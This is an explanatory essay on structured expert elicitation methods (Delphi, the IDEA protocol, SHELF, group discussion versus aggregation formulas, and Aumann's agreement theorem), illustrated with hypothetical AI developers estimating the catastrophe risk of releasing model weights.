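Facilitators can stop when the participants agree or when their answers stop changing. Under a consensus rule, the facilitator might continue until the highest estimate is no more than twice the lowest. Under a stability rule, the rounds might end once nobody changes an estimate by more than a tenth of its value. Suppose A, B and C give 4%, 6% and 15% in the second round and again in the third. Under the stability rule, the exercise ends there and the disagreement is recorded. Under the consensus rule, the rounds continue until somebody gives way, and Dalkey's results suggest that C would be the most likely to do so.

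A consensus rule makes sense only if agreement is a sign of accuracy. Cooke found that how closely the experts in his panels agreed did not predict how well the panel performed. More rounds can also reduce accuracy, which in one of Dalkey's experiments peaked in the second round and then fell. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that a change of opinion is most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and the minority opinion is protected. A consensus rule does not protect the minority opinion, because the rounds continue until nobody holds it.

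Stability has to be measured for each participant, because the median can stay the same while individual estimates change. If A went from 1% to 3% and B from 3% to 1%, the median would still be 3%, even though two of the three developers had changed their minds substantially. Once a round is stable, more feedback of the same kind is unlikely to change much, and the facilitator can report the remaining spread alongside the pooled estimate. Stable answers can still be wrong, and participants in the 2023 study mostly stuck to their answers from the start.

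Real-time Delphi has no rounds. Participants post their estimates and reasons online, see what others have posted, and revise whenever they like. This saves weeks of waiting for questionnaires, but people who answer late see the earlier estimates before giving their own, unless the organisers collect sealed initial estimates before opening the page.

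## The IDEA protocol: discussion followed by private estimates

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) lets participants question one another, then separates them again before they give their final estimates. In a Delphi exercise, by contrast, A and B cannot ask C how it ran its failed test and can only read the facilitator's summary. Researchers based mainly at the University of Melbourne developed IDEA after the Australian government asked for help with decisions about biosecurity, such as how to keep out foreign pests. Researchers have since applied it to engineering, political forecasting, AI misuse and, in the repliCATS project, the credibility of published research.

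### The four steps

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives the most detailed instructions. Before anyone makes an estimate, at least two specialists, preferably from outside the group, check the draft questions for ambiguity. The organisers then hold an introductory call to explain the procedure. From then until the discussion, participants may consult anyone except one another. For example, A's representative could talk to A's engineers, but not to B or C.

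In the first step, Investigate, each participant researches the question alone and sends a first-round estimate to the organisers, often with comments. Participants who work remotely get about two weeks. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until the discussion, because people tend to stay close to figures they are shown. An analyst checks the answers for mistakes, asks participants about any that look wrong, and draws a chart showing every estimate and the group's average, with participants identified only by codenames. Everyone receives the chart and the comments.

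The participants then discuss the results by email, online, by phone or in a workshop. The facilitator guides the conversation without dominating it, picks out contrasting estimates and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. For the release of the weights, the facilitator might ask C what would have to be true for the risk to be only 1%, and ask A the same about 20%. If people have read the question differently, the facilitator clarifies it. Workshops tend to get people more involved, but they cost more, and people who meet in person often reveal their estimates by defending them, so IDEA can't always offer the full anonymity of Delphi.

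After the discussion, each participant gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. This estimate is private and anonymous even if the discussion was not, so A's representative can argue for 1% in front of both rivals and still write down 4%.

Finally, the analyst pools the second-round estimates, usually by taking the mean. The protocol does not prescribe a formula, and the repliCATS software also offers the median and the average of the log-odds. The participants review the results, and the organisers report each person's final estimate alongside the pooled one.

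IDEA does not require participants to agree at any stage. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, argue that when a group agrees on a single number through discussion, its members in effect decide how much weight to give each person's view, and outsiders cannot check or repeat that process. The agreement may also be artificial. Discussion in IDEA is meant only to clarify the question, share evidence and make people consider how they might be wrong.

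### Asking for a range before a best estimate

For each event, IDEA participants state the lowest plausible probability that it will occur, then the highest, and then their best estimate. In the wording Hanea and Hemming give in *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, each question starts with "Realistically", which, like "plausible", discourages useless ranges such as 0% to 100%. The range comes first because people who have already chosen a best estimate tend to set their limits too close to it. Naming both limits also makes participants consider evidence in both directions.

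Suppose A's best estimate is 1%, with a range of 0.2% to 4%, and C's is 20%, with a range of 5% to 40%. The ranges do not overlap, so each developer considers the other's estimate implausible, and the facilitator has a real disagreement to explore. If C's range had been 1% to 40%, it would have included A's best estimate, and C would have conceded that A might be right.

The meaning of the limits is less clear for an event that can happen only once. C's 20% already expresses its uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will follow, so a "highest plausible probability" of 40% has no obvious definition that anyone could check. IDEA's developers reply that the limits are mainly there to improve the best estimate, the only one of the three numbers they recommend using in later calculations. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) say it is sensible to think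 that considering limits improves the best estimate, but that this idea has not been tested enough.

Quantities require a fourth question. For example, to estimate how many people will download the weights in the first month, the developers give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, then say how confident they are that the true number lies within their range. The guide suggests accepting only answers between 50% and 100%, because a lower answer would mean that the true number is more likely to lie outside the range, which people rarely believe.

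One developer might be 60% confident in its range and another 90%, so the analyst converts all the ranges to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If L is the lowest estimate, U the highest, B the best, K the stated confidence and S the common level, the new limits are:

- Lower limit: B − (B − L) × S/K
- Upper limit: B + (U − B) × S/K

If a developer estimates 400,000 downloads and is 60% confident in a range of 250,000 to 700,000, the 80% range is 200,000 to 800,000. When the formula produces an impossible value, such as a negative number of downloads, the analyst replaces it with the nearest possible value.

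Hemming and colleagues cite an earlier experiment to support letting people choose a confidence level that is later converted. It found that people were less overconfident when they had to choose their own. The conversion is crude, since in the example it widens the range by a third, but going from 60% to 80% would require widening it by about half if the distribution were bell-shaped. This matters little while the ranges only serve to start a discussion, and participants can change their converted ranges in the second round.

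The version for probabilities leaves out the question about confidence because answering it would mean giving a probability about a probability, which many people find hard.

### Evidence from a forecasting tournament

The main test of IDEA on probabilities comes from the forecasting tournament that also supplied data for the comparison of 21 pooling formulas. Over four years starting in 2011, 150 people used IDEA on 155 questions. They ranged from self-taught individuals to intelligence analysts and worked in groups of about ten. One question was whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most questions had an answer within a year, so the researchers could calculate Brier scores.

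Hanea, Burgman and colleagues compared each participant's average Brier score before and after discussion. Most participants who changed their estimates moved closer to what actually happened. The paper shows this in a scatter plot but does not give the average change, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

The earlier *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) found that IDEA performed well against an equal-weight average and a prediction market, in which people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. Some of the results were not statistically significant, and the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

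Discussion could have made the participants' errors more alike. To test for this, the researchers measured the average correlation between group members' answers, taking into account how each question turned out. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018), in *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, describe the loss of independence as "relatively modest" and conclude that greater group accuracy made up for it.

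Smaller groups need a smaller gain in individual accuracy to make up for the independence they lose in discussion. In the earlier equal-correlation model of averaging, suppose that discussion raises the error correlation from 0.4 to 0.5. With three developers, the error variance of the mean rises from 0.6v to 0.67v, where v is the variance of each estimator's error, so discussion has to reduce v by at least 10% to compensate. With ten participants, it has to reduce v by 16%, because averaging reduces error more in a larger group and the added correlation removes more of that benefit.

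These results don't show that discussion caused the improvement. No group in the tournament gave two rounds of estimates without a discussion in between, so people may have improved simply because they answered twice. Dalkey's students gained little from thinking again without feedback, which counts against this explanation, but they were answering almanac questions. The tournament's questions were about current affairs, and people may have seen more news by the time they gave their second estimates. Comparison with a group that revised after the same interval without discussion would have shown what the discussion added.

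Individual participants' behaviour provides some indirect evidence. For its last three years, the tournament ran on a website that recorded what people did during the discussion. Among participants who had answered at least 20 questions, those who posted more comments, shared more sources and looked at more of other people's sources had better Brier scores. Wintle, Smith and colleagues similarly found that people who considered a wider range of reasons judged more accurately whether research findings would replicate. But diligent forecasters may both discuss more and forecast better, even if the discussion doesn't help them. Comparing how much active and inactive participants improved between rounds would be more informative.

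Participants also became more confident after the discussion, giving narrower ranges. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues found little sign that narrower ranges went with better estimates. If A, B and C all narrowed their ranges after talking, a regulator would therefore have no good reason to trust their best estimates more. People who were more active in the discussion did not give noticeably narrower ranges, so the researchers suspect that confidence rose because participants had seen one another's ranges. They also leave open whether their results would hold in groups whose members guard information, as rival developers might.

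### Evidence from the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on quantities rather than probabilities. In early 2016 they asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as wind speed, the commercial catch of coral trout and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups. Over ten days, participants emailed comments to the facilitator, who collated and circulated them daily. Fifty-eight participants completed the second round. The researchers could score only 13 questions, because the method for counting stranded turtles changed during the study.

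The typical participant revised three of the 13 best estimates and seven of the ranges. For the typical participant, 67% of revisions to best estimates brought them closer to the truth. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate.

The results for groups were weaker. When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth 52% of the time in the typical group, barely better than chance. One reason is that usually only one or two members revised their answer to a given question, so the average moved little. A revision that improves one member's estimate can also make the average worse. Suppose the true risk of releasing the weights is 10%. The mean of 1%, 3% and 20% is 8%, two points off, because C's overestimate offsets the underestimates of A and B. If C lowered its estimate to 12%, that estimate would be much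 closer to the truth, but the mean would fall to 5.3%.

Six of the eight groups nevertheless became more accurate across all their questions, and their typical gain was about three times the typical loss in the other two. Hemming and colleagues scored accuracy on a scale where zero is perfect and the largest possible error on any one question is 0.31. Before discussion, the median participant scored 0.042 and the median group scored 0.032. The median group score fell to 0.027 after discussion. About two-thirds of the total improvement came from averaging the first-round estimates, which requires no discussion.

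The groups' ranges also became more reliable after the discussion. They were supposed to contain the true value 80% of the time, and the share that did rose from 69% to 77%, so participants had corrected some of their overconfidence. Unlike in the tournament, the ranges did not narrow.

The reef study also had no group that revised without discussing, and news coverage may explain the revisions on at least one question. Press reports of coral bleaching began towards the end of the first round and were appearing almost daily by the end of the discussion. Participants typically raised their estimates of how many reefs would show bleaching, but they may have been responding to the news, to each other's arguments or to both.

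Neither participants' years of experience nor their ratings of their own knowledge predicted how accurate their first-round estimates would be. If the same is true of AI developers, a facilitator should not let the company with the longest record in safety research settle a disagreement by citing that record.

Eighteen people left after the first round, mostly because they were too busy. The researchers excluded their estimates from the final averages, as the guide recommends, and found that including them would have made the groups slightly less accurate. This rule would be risky with only three estimators, because if C withdrew after the discussion, the mean of the first-round estimates would fall from 8% to 2%. Pooling all 58 people's estimates was no more accurate than pooling those of a typical group of five to nine. The developers could reach that size by each nominating two or three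 people, although colleagues who rely on the same internal tests are likely to make similar errors.

### When people answer different questions

Two of the reef questions were ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording. One asked how many reefs would show bleaching, and the other asked on how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. First-round answers to both varied widely, apparently because participants had understood the questions differently, so the facilitator clarified them before the discussion. A question about whether a release "leads to" a catastrophe is unlikely to be clear at the first attempt, given that specialists missed an ambiguity in a question about water temperature.

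People can also misread a clear question. One group had to estimate the number of starfish that divers would count in each two-minute survey of a particular reef. One participant answered 60, then explained during the discussion that this was a mistake and corrected it to 0.6, having apparently confused starfish with the percentage of coral cover. Another had thought the reef was near a different town and lowered their best estimate to 4. A third pointed out that the previous year's count had been only 0.05 and doubted that it would rise more than tenfold. The true figure was 0.14. Only the third comment gave the group new evidence about starfish, but all three helped explain why the estimates differed.

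Such mistakes can badly distort an average. In an example from the practical guide, one participant's estimate was so high that the group's mean was 10.16 starfish, although everyone else had said 0.5 or less. Three people revised their estimates after the discussion, and the mean fell to 0.32. Using the median of the first estimates, which was at most 0.5, would have achieved most of this improvement without any discussion. The reef study also attributes most of its very large individual improvements to the removal of ambiguity. Some of the apparent benefit of discussion may therefore be protection against blunders, which a more robust formula can also provide.

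But taking the median also means ignoring an outlier who is right. A facilitator can ask C how it arrived at 20%, which is a strong practical reason to let the developers talk, even if they never persuade each other.

The guide warns that people often enter proportions where the form asks for percentages. If A means 1% but types 0.01, the analyst will record 0.01%. With B and C unchanged, the geometric mean of odds would drop from 4.1% to 0.9%, low enough to permit a release if the limit were 2%. The analyst might not question the entry, because 0.01% looks like a reasonable estimate for a catastrophe, but A would probably notice the error when its estimate appeared on the chart.

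Correcting a misreading can bring estimates together or drive them apart. Suppose C counted harm from versions of the model that other people modify after release, while A considered only the model as published. If the facilitator rules that modified versions count, A might go from 1% to 5% without changing its mind about the model. The spread would narrow although nobody had presented new evidence or given in to pressure. If B had been counting harm over five years instead of two, the same discussion might lower its estimate from 3% to 1% and widen the gap with C. To find out how much of a change is due to the wording, the facilitator could clarify the question and collect new private estimates before the developers discuss the evidence.

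### What a private second round protects

The private second round protects people who are unconvinced. If C hears A's and B's arguments and still thinks the risk is 20%, it can say so without prolonging the meeting or annoying anyone. The organisers then have a record that C disagreed after hearing the other side. That is more useful to a regulator than C's first-round estimate, which C might have changed after learning what A and B knew.

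Participants in the reef study often used this freedom, and Hemming and colleagues saw little evidence of groupthink. But people who rarely change their answers may be ignoring good arguments. The reef results are consistent with both explanations, because most of the participants' revisions were improvements, and nobody knows how many more they should have made.

Collecting the second-round estimates privately cannot make them independent again. Suppose an unnoticed bug in C's test made the model look more dangerous than it was. C describes the result, and A and B find it convincing. A then privately raises its estimate from 1% to 6%, and B from 3% to 8%, while C stays at 20%. The mean rises from 8% to 11.3%. Each developer has reported what it believes, without yielding to pressure, but the error that affected only C's estimate before the discussion now affects all three.

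A might also offer a reassuring but mistaken argument that C accepts, and C would then lower its private estimate just as sincerely. Giving estimates privately removes the social reasons for agreeing with someone, but the arguments people heard in the discussion can still influence them.

It therefore matters that the organisers keep both rounds. By default, the repliCATS software pools only the second-round estimates, which makes sense if discussion has improved them. But agreement before discussion is stronger evidence than agreement after it, as with Dalkey's students. A regulator who sees both rounds and the reasons for each large change can tell which kind of agreement the estimates show, and can trace a revision back to C's test if someone later finds the bug.

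Hanea, Hemming and Nane say it is still unclear how much discussion is too much, and they know of no large experiment that compares IDEA with other established protocols. They also found no study of how much the facilitator affects the way a group interacts, although IDEA relies on the facilitator to notice misreadings, encourage people with outlying estimates to speak, and decide when to end the discussion.

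## Discussion toward one agreed estimate, and the pull of confident speakers

An IDEA discussion ends with private estimates, which a formula then combines. In a consensus discussion, the members have to agree on a single estimate themselves. A widely used procedure for this is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield.

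### How a SHELF workshop runs

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends inviting four to eight experts. Before the workshop, the organisers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier, which the experts can add to, so that the experts don't overlook evidence that is less recent or memorable. At the workshop, the experts declare any conflicts of interest, practise on a trial question and agree on exactly what they are estimating.

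Each expert then makes private judgements. Suppose developers A, B and C want to estimate how many people will download the weights in the first month. Each representative writes down the lowest and highest plausible numbers, then a median, which the true number is equally likely to be above or below, and finally the quartiles. The facilitator tests the limits by asking everyone to imagine being told that the true number lies just outside them. Anyone who would find that believable should widen their range.

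SHELF relies on medians and quartiles because people judge extreme probabilities badly. O'Hagan asked people on a training course how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take on a Friday evening. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. The sample was small, but the result suggests that companies may struggle to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

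The facilitator next reveals all the judgements and asks the experts to explain their differences, which can take hours. The experts then have to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" might reasonably believe after seeing their judgements and listening to the discussion, though they aren't expected to end up believing the same thing themselves. For example, A might still put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and C at 20%, but both could accept that such an observer would say 6%.

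O'Hagan advises facilitators to change the form of the question at this stage. Experts who have to name the observer's median tend to bargain over a number between their own medians. The facilitator can instead pick three values and ask what probability the observer would give to the true number being above or below each one. Software fits a probability distribution to the answers, and the experts revise them if the result looks wrong. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the developers would have only one probability to agree on. The facilitator could not change the question in this way, and the developers might well end up bargaining over a number between 1% and 20%.

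In O'Hagan's experience, experts have always managed to agree on the imaginary observer's distribution. Imagining this observer evidently helps people agree, but they can still agree on a poor estimate.

### Leaving the weights to the group

SHELF's defenders argue that a group can weigh reasons, whereas a formula uses only the numbers. A group can notice when A and B rely on the same public evaluation. O'Hagan reminds facilitators that an argument isn't twice as good because two people make it.

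O'Hagan also asks whose opinion a pooled estimate represents. None of the three developers believes the risk is 8%, the mean of their estimates. The agreed estimate at least represents what a reasonable observer might think, although the observer is fictional and the people who disagree decide what it thinks.

In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) suggest that SHELF may suit decisions for which there is little evidence, because experts can draw on what others know. They also warn that seeking consensus may understate uncertainty, and consider it less suitable for deciding whether to commission more research. Both situations apply to the release of the weights, because the developers have little evidence and a regulator might want to demand more tests.

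The main objection, which IDEA's developers also raise, is that outsiders can't check or repeat the group's weighting of its members' views. O'Hagan's own case study, of a workshop he ran in 2014 for a British government project, shows the difficulty. Five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They agreed on a 20% probability that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of them had privately put that probability below 25%. O'Hagan writes that the experts had reasons for their answer, but the official record omits them, and he concedes that readers will wonder whether the result is defensible. SHELF records also leave out who said what. A regulator might read that someone described a failed test without learning how far it moved the estimate.

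There is little direct evidence on whether SHELF's estimates are more accurate. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, tested it with three specialists helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The specialists answered questions whose answers the researchers knew. SHELF did better than an equal-weight average and better than Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. All three methods did better than the individual specialists. The panel was as small as a panel of A, B and C would be, but its members were colleagues, two of whom had worked on the same grant application. A single panel of colleagues can't show how SHELF would work among rivals.

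The way a group implicitly weights its members' estimates is sometimes close to a simple formula. Ioannou, Madirolas and colleagues (2018), in *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, asked adolescents to guess the number of sweets in a jar, first alone and then in groups of three. Of the rules tested, the geometric mean of the three first guesses best matched the groups' agreed answers. The groups gave outlying guesses less weight than the ordinary mean does, without ignoring them. The agreed answers were more accurate than the individual guesses, but the geometric mean, which needs no discussion, was at least as accurate. People guessing sweets have few arguments to weigh, however, and the developers should have more to tell each other.

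### When one member dominates

Junior experts may defer to a senior one, and a forceful speaker may carry the group without knowing more than anyone else. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, model this with a single number, w, which runs from 0 (everyone has equal influence) to 1 (one member dictates the answer):

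group answer = w × (dominant member's estimate) + (1 − w) × (mean of all the estimates)

If A dominates with w = 0.5, the group answer is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.5%. The estimate has fallen from 8% without any new evidence, and a regulator with a 5% limit would now allow the release. A's estimate also counts towards the mean, so its influence weight, the total weight it gets in the group answer, is 0.5 + 0.5/3, or two-thirds. B and C have one-sixth each.

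The table shows how far the group would be from the truth, in percentage points, if the true risk were 3% or 15%.

| Dominant member (w = 0.5) | Group answer | Error if the true risk is 3% | Error if the true risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (w = 0) | 8% | 5 | 7 |
| A | 4.5% | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| B | 5.5% | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| C | 14% | 11 | 1 |

If the true risk is 3%, the group's estimate is more accurate than the mean when A or B dominates, because C's high estimate pulls the mean too far up. If the true risk is 15%, the group's estimate is more accurate than the mean only when C dominates.

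Almaatouq and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why concentrated influence sometimes improves accuracy. When people estimate a quantity such as the number of sweets in a jar, most guesses are often fairly low and a few are enormous, which can distort the mean. A dominant member picked at random is unlikely to have made one of the enormous guesses, so usually pulls the group back towards the majority. In the model, this tends to help when people overestimate or their estimates vary widely, but it does harm when they underestimate and their estimates are close together.

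The researchers checked this against four published experiments, in which 2,885 people in 99 groups completed 54 estimation tasks. For each task, they measured whether a bell curve or a distribution with a long upper tail better fitted the first estimates. The longer the tail, the more likely groups were to improve after interacting. Concentrated influence was associated with smaller errors on long-tailed tasks and larger errors on the others. But the researchers assumed that any interaction concentrates influence. People may also have improved on the long-tailed tasks because they noticed their worst mistakes when they talked or saw other answers.

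None of this is a good reason to let one developer dominate. Concentrated influence helps in the model because it limits the damage extreme estimates do to the mean. A median or geometric mean can do that without giving any speaker extra power. The model also assumes every member is equally likely to dominate, whereas a company that wants to release its AI system has more reason to argue its case.

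An agreed estimate of 4.5% doesn't prove that A dominated either. The geometric mean of 1%, 3% and 20% is 3.9%, so a group that behaved like the adolescents would end up close to 4.5% without a dominant member. A might also have had the best arguments.

### Discussion compared with exchanging numbers

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) uses the same model to predict when discussion is better than exchanging numbers alone. The prediction depends on the share of members whose first estimates lie on the same side of the mean as the truth. For A, B and C, this share is two-thirds if the true risk is below their mean of 8%, and one-third if it is above. If dominance is unrelated to accuracy, the share is also the chance that the dominant member pulls the group in the right direction. The group can still overshoot if the mean was already close to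 the truth.

The researchers recruited 4,000 people online and put them in groups of 20. Each group answered one of ten questions, such as the auction price of a Van Gogh drawing. Half of the groups discussed the question for three minutes in a chatroom. In the other half, members saw only each other's numbers and revised their own over several rounds, much as in a Delphi exercise without rationales. The researchers then checked whether each group's mean had moved closer to the truth.

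Overall, the mean improved in 54% of the discussion groups and 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers. Neither result differed clearly from chance. But the mean improved in 69% of discussion groups when most members had started on the same side of it as the truth, and in only 40% when most had started on the other side. For groups that exchanged numbers, the figures were 49% and 44%. Discussion seems to be the riskier method, although the direct comparisons were not statistically clear.

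The most talkative member appeared to steer the discussion. Groups were significantly more likely to improve if that person's first estimate lay on the same side of the mean as the truth. Becker and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier chatroom experiment. A broader measure of how unequally members contributed gave no clear result, perhaps because the number of messages is only a rough guide to influence.

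A regulator can't use this rule to choose a method, because applying it requires knowing whether the true risk is above or below the mean. Under the rule, if the true risk is above 8%, two of the three developers will pull the estimate further below it, and a mistaken release would do the most harm in that case. The rule also doesn't account for what people know. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that conversation may help when one member has valuable information, as C would if it had run a revealing test.

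### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

Becker and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much people talked and how accurate their first estimates were (−0.01 in the earlier data and 0.05 in the new experiment). A group therefore has little reason to let the people who talk most have more influence over its estimate.

Stubbornness is a slightly better sign of accuracy, but still an unreliable one. In an earlier experiment by Becker and others, more accurate people changed their estimates less, so the groups' estimates moved towards theirs. In the new experiment, groups that exchanged numbers became more accurate when their accurate members were the stubborn ones, and less accurate when their inaccurate members were.

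Stated confidence was also a weak guide to accuracy in some of Dalkey's student groups and a fairly good one in others. Ike Silver and Barbara Mellers found that groups can be overconfident, according to Knowledge at Wharton. According to the title of their paper, discussion works better in groups whose confidence is well calibrated. A facilitator has no way to check how well calibrated a group is about AI catastrophes.

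People tend to follow confident speakers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory study in which members of 20 five-person groups rated different ways they might have reached agreement. Sharing arguments got the highest rating, averaging 7.7 out of 10. Following whoever had sounded most confident came second, with 6.0 to 6.9 depending on the question. Following those who had reported high confidence before the discussion got 4.6 to 5.2. Members were apparently swayed more by how sure someone sounded than by how sure that person had been when answering alone.

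### Many small debates or one

The laboratory study repeated a much larger experiment that provides some of the best evidence in favour of discussion. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015, Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answered alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

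The researchers had full data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. Thinking again doesn't explain the gain, because averaging people's second answers to the four questions their groups had not discussed reduced the error by less than 3%. The main studies of IDEA did not include such a comparison.

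The groups' answers were also more accurate than those the researchers calculated by applying seven formulas to the members' first estimates, including the mean, the median, an average weighted by confidence and the answer of the most confident member. So the groups were doing something more useful than deferring to confident people, and their members' accounts suggest that they were exchanging arguments.

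But a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first estimates. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the groups further apart, so each group seems to have made its own mistakes, which partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged several groups. A, B and C would form only one group, so they would have no other groups' answers to average with theirs. Averaging the private answers people gave after the discussion was also more accurate overall than averaging the group answers, though this varied by question. That favours a private second round like IDEA's over an agreed estimate.

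In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each of the four methods. Most groups had four to six members. In the nominal groups, members estimated alone, talked, and then estimated alone again, as in IDEA. The face-to-face groups discussed the questions until they agreed. All the groups estimated ten factual percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000.

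| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 |

Eight experts whom Graefe and Armstrong consulted beforehand all expected meetings to do no better than any other method. Meetings were the least accurate, but the overall differences between methods were small enough to be due to chance. Of the three structured methods, only Delphi was significantly more accurate than the average of its members' first estimates. Participants in the meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers, but they rated the process more highly than participants in Delphi or the markets did. Developers may therefore accept a method more readily if they enjoy it, even if it is no more accurate.

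The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that one discussion adds little to an average of first estimates, and the large gain in Buenos Aires came from combining several discussions. Their questions also differed. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2018) found that discussion improved accuracy when the possible answers covered a wide range, because it helped people prevent and eliminate very large errors. Discussion did about as well as averaging when people had first made independent estimates and the range was naturally bounded, as it is for percentages and risk estimates.

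Neither study gave participants private evidence. Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, and they expect structured methods to do better when people can tell each other something new. Their student groups also had no hierarchy, which probably made the meetings look better than they would in a company.

The developers could borrow the Buenos Aires design if each sent four people. The organisers would form four groups with one person from each company, let the groups talk separately, and average their estimates. *Democratic Forecast* (2022) extended the approach from general knowledge to predictions, and according to its title, small groups predict the future better than individuals and crowds. The developers' groups would be less independent than groups of strangers, however, because C's four representatives would all describe the same test.

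### Which safeguards researchers have tested

None of these experiments varied who spoke first. The closest evidence is O'Hagan's test of anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. About 180 people on his courses estimated the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both. By the same logic, a discussion that opens with A's 1% might end lower than one that opens with C's 20%. SHELF reduces this risk by having everyone write down an estimate before the discussion and then revealing all the estimates together.

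Studies have tested anonymity only indirectly. Delphi's anonymous groups made smaller errors than the face-to-face meetings, but the difference may be due to chance, and Delphi differs from meetings in other ways too. Anonymity also doesn't limit how much each person writes, and in the chatroom experiment, where the participants were anonymous strangers, the most talkative still appeared to steer their groups.

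SHELF depends most on the facilitator, who has to draw out quiet members, restrain talkative ones and stop people from repeating themselves. O'Hagan considers the facilitator's expertise as important as the experts' own, whereas according to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator who follows the instructions carefully should be able to do a competent job. No experiment seems to have settled the question. The Buenos Aires groups did well with moderators who only wrote down the answers, but their members had nothing to gain from a particular answer.

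O'Hagan says it isn't possible to tell which of the leading protocols is most accurate. A proper test would require many experts, randomly assigned to different methods, and many questions in their own field with answers researchers could later check. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* likewise found little empirical evidence for almost all the choices existing guidelines recommend. It favors individual estimates but allows that group discussion may be necessary when experts are hard to find.

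Becker and colleagues recommend making sure that everyone contributes equally. This follows from their model, but their experiment didn't test it. A facilitator could easily give each developer the same speaking time. Equal time would limit how much A could say, but B and C might still find A more convincing than its evidence warranted.

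## How exchanging reasons can add information

Suppose developers A and B each initially estimate a 2% risk that a release would end in catastrophe. Each then sees a test result that is five times as likely if the release would end in catastrophe as if it would not. Each developer's odds of catastrophe rise from 1:49 to 5:49, so both report a probability of 5/54, or about 9.3%.

If A and B ran separate tests with independent errors, anyone who knows both results should multiply the odds by five twice, which gives 25 to 49, or about 34%. If A and B read the same public test, that result counts only once, and the estimate stays at 9.3%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 9.3% in both cases. A regulator relying on any of these and tolerating risks up to 10% would therefore allow the release in both cases, although it should block the release if the tests were separate.

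The developers' reasons might reveal other evidence that would produce the same two reports of 9.3%. A and B may each have relied on a shared public result that doubles the odds and a private result of their own that multiplies them by 2.5. Counting the public result once and each private result once gives about 20%. If A and B instead relied only on a public test, and developer C knows of a bug that makes it worthless, the estimate goes back to 2%.

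Estimates that differ are just as hard to interpret. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) considers how to combine forecasts without knowing how the experts' evidence overlaps. In one special case, one of two experts knows everything the other knows and has further evidence, so the better-informed expert's estimate is the right one to use. If C has read everything A has and also ran a test that went badly, a regulator should prefer C's 20% to any average of 20% and A's 1%. But if A knows about C's test and has found a flaw in it, the regulator should prefer A's 1%.

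### What ideal reasoners learn from numbers alone

Perfectly rational estimators could do better than a formula, because each would treat the other's number as a clue to what the other had seen. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their final probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those final probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

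To prove this, let E be everything that is common knowledge between A and B. If it is common knowledge that A's probability of catastrophe is a, then A's probability is a in every situation consistent with E. The average over those situations, which is the probability of catastrophe given E, is therefore also a. By the same argument, if B's probability, b, is common knowledge, the probability given E is b. That probability can have only one value, so a = b.

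Aumann illustrates the result with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. One person tosses it once, sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other tosses it once, sees tails and says 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed once, they can infer each other's results from these estimates, and both move to 1/2.

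But someone who saw three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3, so the two people learn much less from each other's numbers if neither knows how many times the other tossed. The right answer is 4/7 if the first person saw three heads in four tosses and the second saw a single tail, but 3/7 if the first saw a single head and the second saw three tails in four tosses. AI developers are usually in this position, because they can't tell from a risk estimate how much testing it is based on.

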